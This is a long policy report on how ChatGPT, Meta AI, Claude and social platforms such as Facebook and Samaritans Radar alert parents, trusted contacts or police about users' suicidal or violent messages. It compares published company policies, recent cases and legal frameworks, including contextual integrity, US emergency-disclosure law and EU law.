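OpenAI introduced alerts for parents on 29 September 2025, seven months before Trusted Contact. The alerts work only if a parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. When the system detects possible self-harm, trained reviewers look at the conversation and decide whether to contact the parent. Awesome Capital's *For 2nd time in a month, OpenAI rolls out parental controls* (2025), a repost of a WIRED article, reported that parents could expect an alert within hours of a flag. The alert would not quote the chat, but parents could ask when the conversation had taken place. In the example email OpenAI showed WIRED, the subject line raised safety concerns without explicitly mentioning suicide.

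Meta's alerts are part of Instagram's parental supervision, which both parent and teenager must agree to, according to International Business Times Australia's *Instagram Suicide Search Alerts*. In *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Meta promised to notify both of them before it began telling parents about repeated searches for suicide or self-harm content. In July 2026, it extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats, and people review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta did not mention advance notice to teenagers in that announcement.

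Character.AI, a role-play platform popular with young people, gave parents information about how their children used it, but as of September 2025 it didn't notify them of suicidal talk.

The companies' published descriptions compare as follows:

| | Adult with a trusted contact on ChatGPT | Teenager linked to a parent on ChatGPT | Supervised teenager using Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who agrees in advance** | User and contact | Teenager and parent | Teenager and parent |
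| **Notice to the user before review** | Yes | None described | None described |
| **Notice to the user after an alert** | None described | None described | None described |
| **What the recipient gets** | A general statement that suicide came up, with advice | The type of concern, with support resources where available | An alert that the teenager may be at risk, with expert resources |

The alerts covered by a teenager's agreement have also expanded. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. By the end of November, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also listed signs of disordered eating as a reason for an alert. A girl who linked her account in 2025, when the alerts concerned self-harm, may now be writing to ChatGPT about food without knowing that her mother could be told. OpenAI doesn't say on that page whether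 it informed families who had already linked their accounts.

Around August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* told teenagers, in the instructions for inviting a parent, that linking allows the parent to "receive safety notifications in limited situations". By late November, OpenAI had removed that sentence from the instructions. The overview at the top still mentions the notifications, but describes them from the parent's side.

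Teenagers can decline the invitation, and Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted at launch that they could turn the controls off later. Unlinking ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent, which will start an argument in some homes. OpenAI describes no way for a teenager to contest an alert before it goes out.

There is a reasonable case for giving teenagers less of a veto than adults. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, supported Meta's alerts, arguing that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if a child may be at risk of self-harm. That need justifies telling a parent over the teenager's objection, but not hiding the alert from the teenager, who will probably find out anyway when the parent comes to talk.

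Notice matters more because both companies prefer false alarms to missed cases. If a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. In the invented example from earlier, 13.5 of about 113 flagged users were at risk, and strict reviewers confirmed 17 flags, about 12 of them correctly. Suppose more cautious reviewers passed on 98% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. They would send about 43 alerts, of which 13 would be right. One more teenager at risk would get help, and about 25 more families would be frightened by a false alarm. Many parents would accept that. But about 70% of the alerts would be wrong, and without notice, those teenagers couldn't correct the mistake until their parents had already heard.

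### When the parent is the danger

Dana can pick her sister because she trusts her. A teenager on ChatGPT can link only to a parent or guardian, and only to one at a time. The linked adult might be the safer of two parents, but can't be an older cousin or a school counsellor. Trusted Contact is closed to anyone under 18.

Suppose a boy of 15 tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father beats him, and his father is the linked parent. OpenAI's published rules contain no exception for this. Tech Edition (2025) pointed out that the company hadn't explained what it would do if a child was at risk from a parent, and OpenAI still hadn't addressed the question on its help page at the end of November 2026. Meta's July announcement doesn't cover it either. The father wouldn't see the accusation, since the alert contains no transcript, but he would learn that his son had been talking about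 something serious. The reviewers may have private instructions for such cases, but the boy can't know that. The safe course for him is to write nothing or to unlink the accounts, though his father would be told if he unlinked them. OpenAI did plan for contacting the police or emergency services, but for cases where it can't reach a parent.

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with children, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, in July and August 2025. Each looked at two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each. Several objected to replies that assumed the parent was trustworthy. In one scenario the parent might have been abusing drugs, and an interviewee thought that talking to the mother could put the child at more risk. Another made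 a similar point about a child without enough to eat, whose parent might be struggling with an addiction. In discussing Trusted Contact, Cha and colleagues also warn that a guardian who monitors a young person could be the one doing the harm. This concern applies much more to parental alerts, because the young person has so little choice over who receives them.

The practitioners didn't always agree about when it was safe to involve a parent. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner considered it potentially very dangerous and another endorsed it. A reviewer who has only the chat will face the same uncertainty. The practitioners usually favored asking the young person for more context before recommending anything, and a company could do that before it contacts a parent.

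### How to word a notice to a teenager

The interviews were about chatbots' replies and didn't test notices about alerts, but some of the advice still applies. One practitioner warned that telling a child that school staff are mandatory reporters, who must by law report suspected abuse, would "probably terrify a kid" and discourage them from seeking help, even though it is true. A sentence about alerting a parent could easily have the same effect. The warning is one person's prediction, and a trial of confidentiality promises to adolescents, covered later, provides more direct evidence. Cha and colleagues also found that participants weren't always clear about whether they wanted chatbots to leave out off-putting information or present it more gently, so the interviews are a weak argument for not telling users about alerts.

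The practitioners were more definite about presentation. Young people may stop reading after the first paragraph, so the most important point should come early. They may turn away from a label such as "abuse" or "neglect" even when it fits their situation. An affirming message should accompany the resources, and a chatbot should explain its limits without seeming to push the child away. One interviewee wanted a notice, something like a nutrition label, telling people before they first use a chatbot that it is an AI and makes mistakes. That notice could also include who may receive an alert.

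A notice that followed this advice might read: "Thank you for sharing this. Someone on our safety team may read this chat and tell your mum that you could use some support. She won't see what you wrote. If telling her could put you in danger, or if we've misunderstood, please say so here."

The last sentence is the hardest for an operator to honour. A teenager who is at risk and simply doesn't want his mother to know could claim to be afraid of her, and a reviewer often couldn't tell whether this was true. If the claim cancelled the alert, the teenagers it is meant to help could easily avoid it. It would be better for the reviewer to contact a different adult. The company would need that adult's name in advance, so it should ask the teenager for one privately when he links the account, and not show the answer to the parent.

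## Reports to the police about chatbot conversations

A company that alerts Dana's sister or a teenager's parent hopes they will offer support. If it reports a user to the police instead, her conversation can become evidence against her. Chatbot companies make these reports, which they usually call referrals, without waiting for a warrant or a request. OpenAI made more than 200 of them between July and September 2026. The companies' published reasons for referrals mostly concern danger to other people. But a threat can be hard to tell from an outburst of distress, and some users write about killing both someone else and themselves.

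### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human reviewers decided to ban the account but not to tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account to the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome depended on where OpenAI had set that threshold, since the software had found the account and people had read it.

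The attacker could not have read about the threshold at the time of the ban in June 2025, because OpenAI didn't publish its rule about imminent threats until 26 August, in the middle of a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reported that OpenAI had announced the rule quietly and that the announcement had made people furious.

O'Leary's letter revealed that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for police referrals during the preceding months without announcing it. Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing, and under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. The company's public statements that winter still contained only the August wording. OpenAI told users about the change in a post on 28 April 2026, days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to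 the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the post didn't mention Tumbler Ridge. The Next Web (2026) added that the new criteria are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time, so users can't assume that the policy they once read still applies.

After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The ban had alerted only the attacker that the company had noticed something.

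### The woman who used Claude like a diary

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the arrest report, in which investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that a human review team had read the messages and reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly, so this account of its procedure comes from the police.

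She could have known that a report was possible. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, which had taken effect 16 days earlier, the company may share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". In its consumer terms, Anthropic also reserves the right, "at our sole discretion", to report what users type. But she couldn't have learned from either document how a flag leads to a report, who makes the decision or which facts count. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) inferred from the diary remark that she hadn't realised employees could read her chats.

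Anthropic explains its crisis banner much better, but it doesn't promise that chats won't go to the police. A user who has read that her chats aren't sent to the helplines could easily conclude that what she writes to Claude in distress isn't shared with anyone.

The diary remark raises a legal question, though it may also sound like an excuse. Cheon and colleagues observe that some laws on threats apply only if the threat reached another person or could have been seen by one, and it is unclear whether text typed only to a chatbot qualifies. Clearer notice might count against a defendant, because a user who knows that staff read flagged messages would find it harder to claim that she was writing to nobody.

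### What the companies have published

OpenAI gives the fullest description of its procedure. Its page on *Transparency and content moderation* tells users that automated systems scan for violations and that staff may review flagged content. According to the April 2026 post, trained reviewers then look at the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate the case more deeply and assess the risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI hasn't published. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

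The other companies have published much less. This table summarises the wording that Cheon and colleagues collected in October 2026:

| Company | Stated grounds for sharing a conversation | Who decides | Are self-harm cases excluded from police reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Yes, as of August 2025 |
| **Anthropic** | Serious harm to any person or to property; also the company's sole discretion | Not stated | No |
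| **Microsoft** | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | No |
| **Meta** | Emergencies, but also fraud, property and "protecting you or others" | Not stated | No |
| **Google** | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | No |
| **xAI** | Rights and property; the personal safety of any person | Not stated | No |

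Google refers to sharing "outside of Google" and xAI to disclosing information "to others", but neither names the police as a recipient. The Microsoft entry comes from a company-wide page, and nothing on it shows that it applies to the Copilot chatbot.

The OpenAI row also leaves out part of what the company has published. OpenAI's privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still allows it to share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. A user who reads only the April post will think that OpenAI tells the police only about planned violence. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence to the privacy policy that limits referrals to the cases in the post.

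None of the six companies promises to tell a user that it has reported her. This is odd, because all of them except xAI promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government asks for their data. Google also promises to notify users after an emergency request if it learns that the emergency has passed. Dana could therefore expect to hear eventually if a government agency urgently requested her chats from Google, but not if Google volunteered them.

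Few figures on these reports have been published. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests and no earlier figure for comparison. The company linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't said which figures the reports will include.

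The total is small for a service with more than 900 million weekly users, at roughly one referral for every 4.5 million. But OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments for the whole first half of 2026, so the company now apparently starts far more emergency disclosures than the authorities request. OpenAI also reviews each government request before disclosing anything, and in the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. When OpenAI itself decides that there is an emergency, nobody outside the company checks that decision before the conversation reaches the police. The most useful figure for the new report would therefore be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger.

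### Whether OpenAI still keeps self-harm cases from the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring" self-harm cases to the police, and its published statements suggest that this is still its policy. Its April 2026 post mentions the police only in connection with harm to others, and Cheon and colleagues treated the August 2025 statement as still in force when they checked in October 2026. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the statement, and the word "currently" leaves room for a change. Because OpenAI loosened its criteria for violence without announcing it, a dated confirmation of the self-harm policy would be useful.

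The statement also has gaps. OpenAI's plans for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's include contacting the police or emergency services if it can't reach a parent. A user who threatens to kill his family and then himself falls under the rule on harm to others, so his suicidal messages could reach the police too.

The other companies don't exclude self-harm. Anthropic's phrase "any person" covers the user herself, and so does Meta's "you or others". In its December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic describes pointing suicidal users to helplines and trusted people, but doesn't rule out a police report. None of this shows that these companies send officers to suicidal users, but Dana can't rule it out from their policies.

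### The US rule on emergency disclosure

The Stored Communications Act restricts what American email and messaging providers may do with their customers' stored messages. The police normally need a warrant to read them, but section 2702 of the act (18 U.S.C. 2702) lets providers hand them over voluntarily in certain situations, including emergencies. If a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay, it may give a government body the communications that relate to the emergency. A parallel clause covers account records.

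This rule permits disclosure but does not require it. OpenAI broke no duty under it by staying silent in June 2025, and Anthropic would have been free to stay silent in September 2026. The rule requires only a good-faith belief, so a company that honestly mistakes a novelist's draft for a real emergency probably complies. "Any person" includes the user, so this rule does not dictate OpenAI's policy on self-harm. Section 2702 does not require the provider to tell the user afterwards. Its other exceptions cover the user's consent and the protection of the provider's own rights or property.

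US law is much stricter about child sexual abuse material, which companies must report once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

Congress passed the act in 1986 for messages that one person sends to another, and it is unsettled whether it covers a conversation with a company's own software. Cheon and colleagues leave that question open and use the act only as a benchmark. If the act does not apply, users would have less protection, because neither its general ban on disclosure nor the exceptions to that ban would apply.

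### Judging the policies by contextual integrity

Since the law leaves so much to the companies, Cheon and colleagues asked what conditions would justify a referral and whether the companies' policies meet them. They used contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information moves within settings that have their own norms, and that sharing it violates privacy when it breaks those norms. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's rash with a dermatologist but not with the patient's employer. Under the theory, a flow of information needs a new justification if any of five things changes: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, or the terms on which it moves.

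A referral changes who receives a conversation and why. Dana writes to get an answer. A classifier then scans the same words for danger, a reviewer reads them to decide whether to make a report, the police receive them to prevent harm, and a prosecutor may use them to punish. Each step can look minor compared with the one before, so Cheon and colleagues compare every step with the original conversation. They start from the position that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They accept detection and review for safety if the company discloses the scope and standards of both.

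For the conditions, they looked at counselling, online posts and private messages, each of which resembles a chatbot conversation in some way. They then compared three sets of American rules that allow someone to break a confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules, the emergency exception in section 2702, and California's rules for psychotherapists, which a later section takes up. They call a condition "required" if no referral is justified without it, "presumptive" if it allows only narrow exceptions announced in advance, and "recommended" if it merely improves protection. The result is eight criteria, the last of which takes up two rows here:

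| Condition | Strength | Companies whose documents meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | OpenAI |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | OpenAI |
| An identifiable target | Presumptive | None |
| A person decides, based on facts in the conversation, using factors disclosed in advance | Required | None in full; OpenAI discloses no decisive factors |
| A suitable recipient, so that self-harm cases don't go to the police | Recommended | OpenAI |
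| Only the necessary information, with its types disclosed | Required | None in full; Microsoft comes closest |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Advance notice of criteria and procedures | Required | OpenAI, apart from its structured criteria |
| Notice to the user once the risk has passed | Recommended | None |

All three sets of rules mention urgency in some form, but Cheon and colleagues require imminence only by default, because a strict requirement would rule out reporting a user who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't named a day. They allow a referral in such cases if the means and preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed both the intent and a realistic chance that the user will carry it out. Someone who writes "I want to kill them" in a rage, with no plan, should be directed to counselling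 and not reported to the police. If a user threatens his family and himself, the company should pass on to the police only the threat to the family and direct him to crisis support.

The evidence consists of 27 public documents from the six companies. Three of the study's authors each judged every company on eight points, and in the final round all three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements. The method is weakest in its treatment of conflicting documents. All three raters at first read OpenAI's broad privacy policy as the real scope of its referrals. They then adopted a principle that a specific safety post overrides a general policy, and judged seven of the points again. That principle produced OpenAI's good marks on severity and imminence. If the general policies prevail, no company limits its referrals to dangers to life or safety. A careful user might well read the documents as the raters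 first did, since OpenAI doesn't state which one governs. The findings about targets, decisive factors and notice afterwards hold on either reading.

Under the criteria, disclosing the decisive factors in advance is "required", but no company does it. Taken literally, this means that none of the six companies could now justify reporting a user who writes that he will stab a named person tonight, although Cheon and colleagues want a company to report him. It would be more sensible to treat the missing disclosure as a fault in the company's policy, for which the company should answer, and to judge the report to the police by the danger.

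On that reading, the framework handles the Florida arrest reasonably. The alleged messages named a target and a weapon, though apparently no date, so a report could fall under the exception for concrete preparations if the reviewers had good grounds to think she meant it. Prosecuting her for the messages is a separate matter. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should first review any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They borrow the idea from US rules on addiction treatment records, which prosecutors can't use against a patient without consent or a court order.

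Under the recommendation to disclose decisive factors, a company would publish that its reviewers look for a target, means, timing and preparations, but would keep its classifiers secret. Someone planning an attack could then leave out the target and date, but OpenAI's looser criteria already allow for users who don't mention them. The disclosure would mostly help people like Dana, who could see that an angry message about her landlord doesn't meet the test.

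### Telling the user when others are in danger

Another Florida case shows why a company might not tell a user that it has reported him. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and later wrote that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages in May, and officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was so worried about his reaction. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. If OpenAI had told him about the report the day it was made, he would have had a reason to act before anyone reached her.

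Even if a company does not tell a user that it is reporting him to the police, closing his account can alert him. OpenAI aims to close an account as soon as it finds a serious violation, and in October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end chats automatically when someone fixates on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that several such endings may lead to a temporary pause of the account. A man who loses his account just after describing a murder can guess that somebody has read the description. If the company intends to report him, it should do so before closing the account, so that the police have a chance to protect the other person before he is alerted.

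The reasons for not telling users about a report also weaken with time. Users who are arrested find out anyway, but those the police decide not to pursue may never learn that officers have read their private messages. This second group includes the people most likely to have been reported by mistake. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its April post does not describe a way to appeal a referral to the police.

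A notice afterwards should include a copy of what the company sent. In the ex-girlfriend case, the police file contained the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for a Brazilian farmer, whom OpenAI reported over alleged plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, complained of the same omission. The farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody. Leaving out the replies could hide that a user was answering a question, continuing a story or following the chatbot's lead, although sending less usually protects privacy. Context can also help the police. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reported that the ex-boyfriend had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, while his lawyer later said he owned none.

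Timing the notice to the user is difficult because the company rarely knows when the danger is over. Cheon and colleagues would let the company delay or omit the notice if telling the user would obstruct an investigation or increase the risk, as long as it records why. A workable rule would be a default delay of, say, 90 days, which the police could extend. The police should also be able to stop the notice if it might provoke a stalker into starting again.

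General advance notice carries little of this risk, since it doesn't reveal that anyone has reported a particular user. One sentence at sign-up would be enough: "Our staff may read flagged chats and report serious threats of violence to the police." Had the woman in Florida seen such a notice, she might have used a paper notebook instead. That would have spared her an arrest if she was venting, but it would have left the sheriff without warning if she meant what she allegedly wrote. This is a real drawback, but it would take a great many undetected attacks to justify letting hundreds of millions of people believe that they are writing a private diary.

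### Telling the user when the danger is to herself

If Dana is the only person at risk, most of the case for secrecy disappears, because nobody else needs protection from her reaction. The remaining reason is that, if warned, she might hurt herself or leave before help arrives. But an unexpected visit from armed officers is frightening and sometimes dangerous. Cheon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mason Marks, who warned that automated suicide detection could lead to confrontations with the police and needless involuntary hospital stays. A warning would let Dana explain about Lisbon, ring her sister or agree to a call from a crisis service, any of which could make the visit unnecessary.

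Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, ChatGPT tells a suicidal user about a possible alert before anyone sends it, so the company evidently believes it can do this safely. A police visit is harsher than an alert to a trusted contact, which makes the warning more important when the police are involved. A company that sends emergency services to suicidal users should therefore tell them at the time, unless a reviewer has a specific reason to think the message would put the person in more danger. Crisis lines have faced this choice for decades, and their policies differ.

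When a user threatens both himself and someone else, the company should not tell him about the report until the police have had a chance to act, because the other person's safety has to come first. ChatGPT or Claude can still offer him a helpline in the meantime, since that doesn't reveal the report.

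## Social platforms that scan posts for suicide risk

Facebook's software had led to more than 1,000 visits to users who seemed suicidal by September 2018, seven years before OpenAI published its rule on police referrals. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still runs the system. The British charity Samaritans had tried something similar in 2014 with an app that lasted nine days.

### Samaritans Radar

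Samaritans, best known for its telephone helpline, launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users, on 29 October 2014. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for keywords and phrases linked to distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. In its launch statement, Samaritans (2014) described the alerts as a second chance to see a worrying tweet, and a senior Twitter employee praised the project.

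If Dana had tweeted her remark about spring and Radar had picked it up, a former colleague who followed her and subscribed to Radar would have received an email saying that someone he followed might be going through a tough time, but Dana would have received nothing. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), the charity's website stated that Radar would not notify the people a subscriber followed.

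A tweet sent at three in the morning to a few dozen followers soon disappears from view, and many people wrote with that in mind. Radar retrieved these tweets and delivered them to subscribers under the name of a suicide prevention charity. Samaritans argued that subscribers could see the tweets anyway. A former Samaritans volunteer asked what would happen if a subscriber was a stalker, who would now learn when his target was most vulnerable. Other users expected to censor themselves on a site where they had found support. Critics thought Radar would drive discussion of distress "underground", which a Samaritans director had warned at the launch could result from ignoring distress online.

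The opt-out was also poor. Samaritans first meant it for organisations that often tweeted the trigger phrases. After the complaints, it extended the opt-out to individuals, but they had to write to the charity to use it. To stop alerts about her mood, Dana would have had to hear of the app and then put her name on a list held by a suicide prevention charity.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. The charity's chief executive told Civil Society that Radar "was not the right online tool". On its website, Samaritans now acknowledges the complaint that the people being monitored "were never notified or asked to consent", and says it deleted all the data.

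In a December 2014 letter, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rejected Samaritans' claim that it was not legally responsible for the data, because the charity had decided why and how the app would process people's tweets. Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter in full. Samaritans had also stored the flagged tweets and a count of flags against users' IDs. It had neither told these people about the processing nor asked for their consent, because it believed it had no duties to them.

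The regulator also rejected the argument that public tweets raise no privacy issue, since few people would expect their tweets to trigger an email from Samaritans. It cited press reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. No person checked the alerts before they went out. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with data protection law, though it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered actual damage in the short time the app ran.

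Notifying Dana would have only partly solved the problem. "One of your followers has received an alert about you" is true, but it wouldn't tell her which follower. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids this by letting the person being monitored choose who receives the alert, whereas Radar let the recipients choose whom to monitor.

### How Facebook finds and reviews posts

Facebook at first relied on users to report suicidal posts. From 2011, if someone reported a friend's post, Facebook emailed the friend and encouraged them to contact a crisis line. In 2017 the company added software that looks for such posts itself.

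*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how Facebook identifies posts that may signal suicide risk. Classifiers score a post and its comments by how closely they resemble confirmed cases. Another program combines those scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week to determine whether a reviewer sees the post. Early versions flagged too many jokes, such as students exaggerating about homework. Engineers improved the system by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, which helped more than training it on millions of ordinary posts.

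If the reviewer thinks the author is at risk, Facebook shows the author helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, it may also contact local authorities, who can visit to see whether the person is safe (a "wellness check").

The published figures mostly count checks and referrals. The 1,000 checks in Card's account all followed from automatic detection. In July 2026 Meta reported more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide during the previous year, or about 52 a day, but it didn't say how many began with software and how many with a worried friend. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show how much the automated system has grown, and neither figure shows how many of the people were in danger.

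New Atlas summarised a New York Times review of four police reports on cases that Facebook had started. The police reached the person in time in one case and too late in two. In the fourth, a woman told the officers at her door that she wasn't suicidal, but they didn't believe her and demanded that she go to hospital for an evaluation. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the last one shows how a false positive can harm someone when it gets past a human reviewer.

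Facebook described this system to the public in blog posts and on its safety pages, which few people read before posting about their distress. Neither Card nor Meta's current safety page describes a way to opt out, or a message telling users that a reviewer has read their post or that the police are coming. The helpline prompt is the only notice users get at the time. If Dana saw one under her post, she wouldn't know whether Facebook was doing anything else.

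### The designers and their critics

*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), written by members of the Facebook team and published in *Philosophy & Technology*, describes the values and interests that competed during the system's development and how the team balanced them. Most companies are less open than this. But an article in a philosophy journal doesn't inform Facebook's users, and the team members were justifying their own decisions.

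In February 2019 Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, argued in a medical journal that Facebook should meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* quoted Torous saying that the average user "may not even realize this is happening". Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, replied that getting people help quickly was crucial and that the company was committed to being more transparent. Facebook also said that it was not collecting health data, because the software looked for worrying content and didn't measure anyone's overall risk of suicide.

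The two sides disagreed about whether Facebook was running a safety feature or a medical screening programme or experiment. If it was screening or experimenting on people, they should have been able to refuse. If it was running a safety feature, asking for consent would be strange, as it would be for a lifeguard watching a beach. The lifeguard comparison is reasonable for a helpline prompt but not for a police visit, which can end with someone in hospital against their will.

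Mason Marks, the legal scholar who warned about confrontations with the police, went further than Barnett and Torous and concluded that the system's risks to public health were high and its benefits unclear (*Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, The Regulatory Review, 2019). In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), he also listed among the risks stigma and the possibility that prediction itself might increase suicides. He wanted such programmes to be opt-in.

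A reply to Marks in Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* objected that people who opt out are probably more likely to be suicidal than people who opt in, so allowing users to opt out would remove the people the system is meant to find. The reply acknowledged that "the empirics could go either way". It also denied that anyone has a right to attempt suicide without interference. But someone might opt out for other reasons, such as a frightening encounter with the police, and still welcome a call from a counsellor.

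*Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* proposes a more promising arrangement. The platform would alert the user directly and help with a safety plan, but would share data with mental health professionals only if the user had opted in. People who declined to share would still get some help. However, the arrangement offers little to a user in immediate danger who has not opted in and ignores the alert, and those are the cases in which Facebook calls the police.

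### Why the European Union got a different system

Facebook excluded Europe when it extended its suicide-risk detection beyond the United States in November 2017. Instagram, which Meta also owns, later cited "important legal considerations under EU law". The Journal reported that in early 2019 Facebook approached Ireland's data protection regulator, its lead regulator in the EU, about expanding the tool.

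Facebook was already running part of the system in the EU and described continuing talks with regulators, so *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) goes too far in saying that the EU had "banned" the algorithm. The paper is more useful on the legal obstacle, which is that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, including mental health. A company can process such data with a person's explicit consent, but Facebook had never asked users for specific consent to this. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but it covers only people who are incapable of consenting, which can't be true of everyone whose posts the software scans.

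Much therefore depends on whether a suicide score is health data. Facebook said it wasn't. But the British regulator had found it highly likely that some tweets flagged by Radar revealed information about a person's mental health, even though it was applying an older and generally weaker law.

In November 2020 Facebook and Instagram began using some of the technology in the EU. According to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020), the software could make a post less visible if it probably broke the rules, and remove it automatically if the software was very confident that it did. Oddly, privacy law kept the company from sending the post to a reviewer, so nobody could follow up by offering help or calling an ambulance.

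Meta introduced human review in the UK in April 2022, after talking to the health department and the data protection regulator. At that time the EU was the only place still without it. Meta's current safety page, *Suicide prevention*, doesn't clarify whether this has changed. It states only that the company uses the technology to get people help "in many countries".

### What Meta does now, including in chats with its AI

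On Facebook and Instagram, software still looks for worrying phrases and comments and puts the most urgent reports at the top of the reviewers' queue. In February 2026, Instagram began alerting parents when teens repeatedly search for self-harm content. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported the alerts' arrival on Facebook on 29 October.

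Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, directs people who may be suicidal to crisis helplines. In July 2026 Meta announced that it was also building a way to contact emergency services if a conversation with an adult or teenager suggested an imminent risk of suicide. It did not mention warning the user first. OpenAI's published policy is not to contact emergency services in such cases, so the same message could lead to a police visit if sent to one chatbot but not the other.

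The company presented this as an extension of its work on posts, but Dana may think of a chat as private, whereas she publishes a post for other people to read. A chat also has no comments from friends, which helped Facebook's classifiers tell a crisis from a joke. Meta therefore has less evidence about a user's state of mind in a chat, and a stronger reason to tell her who may read it.

### When EU law requires an explanation

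Outside suicide prevention, it is fairly settled that a social platform that takes down a post or suspends an account should tell the user which rule they broke and how to appeal. Civil society groups and academics set this out in the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, and the EU has since made much of it law. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, requires a company to give the user a "statement of reasons" when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms.

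The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the law or term of service the company relied on, and explain how to contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision. The company must send it by the time the restriction takes effect.

Most supportive interventions fall outside this duty. If a platform shows Dana a helpline number, her post stays up and nobody accuses her of breaking a rule. A call to the emergency services doesn't restrict her post either. Applied to a post by Dana, Article 17 gives these results:

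| What the platform does | Must it send a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| Removes the post for breaking its rules | Yes |
| Hides the post from recommendations for breaking its rules | Yes |
| Stops recommending the post, although its rules allow it | Arguable |
| Shows Dana a helpline number | No |
| Has a reviewer read the post | No |
| Asks the police to visit her | No |

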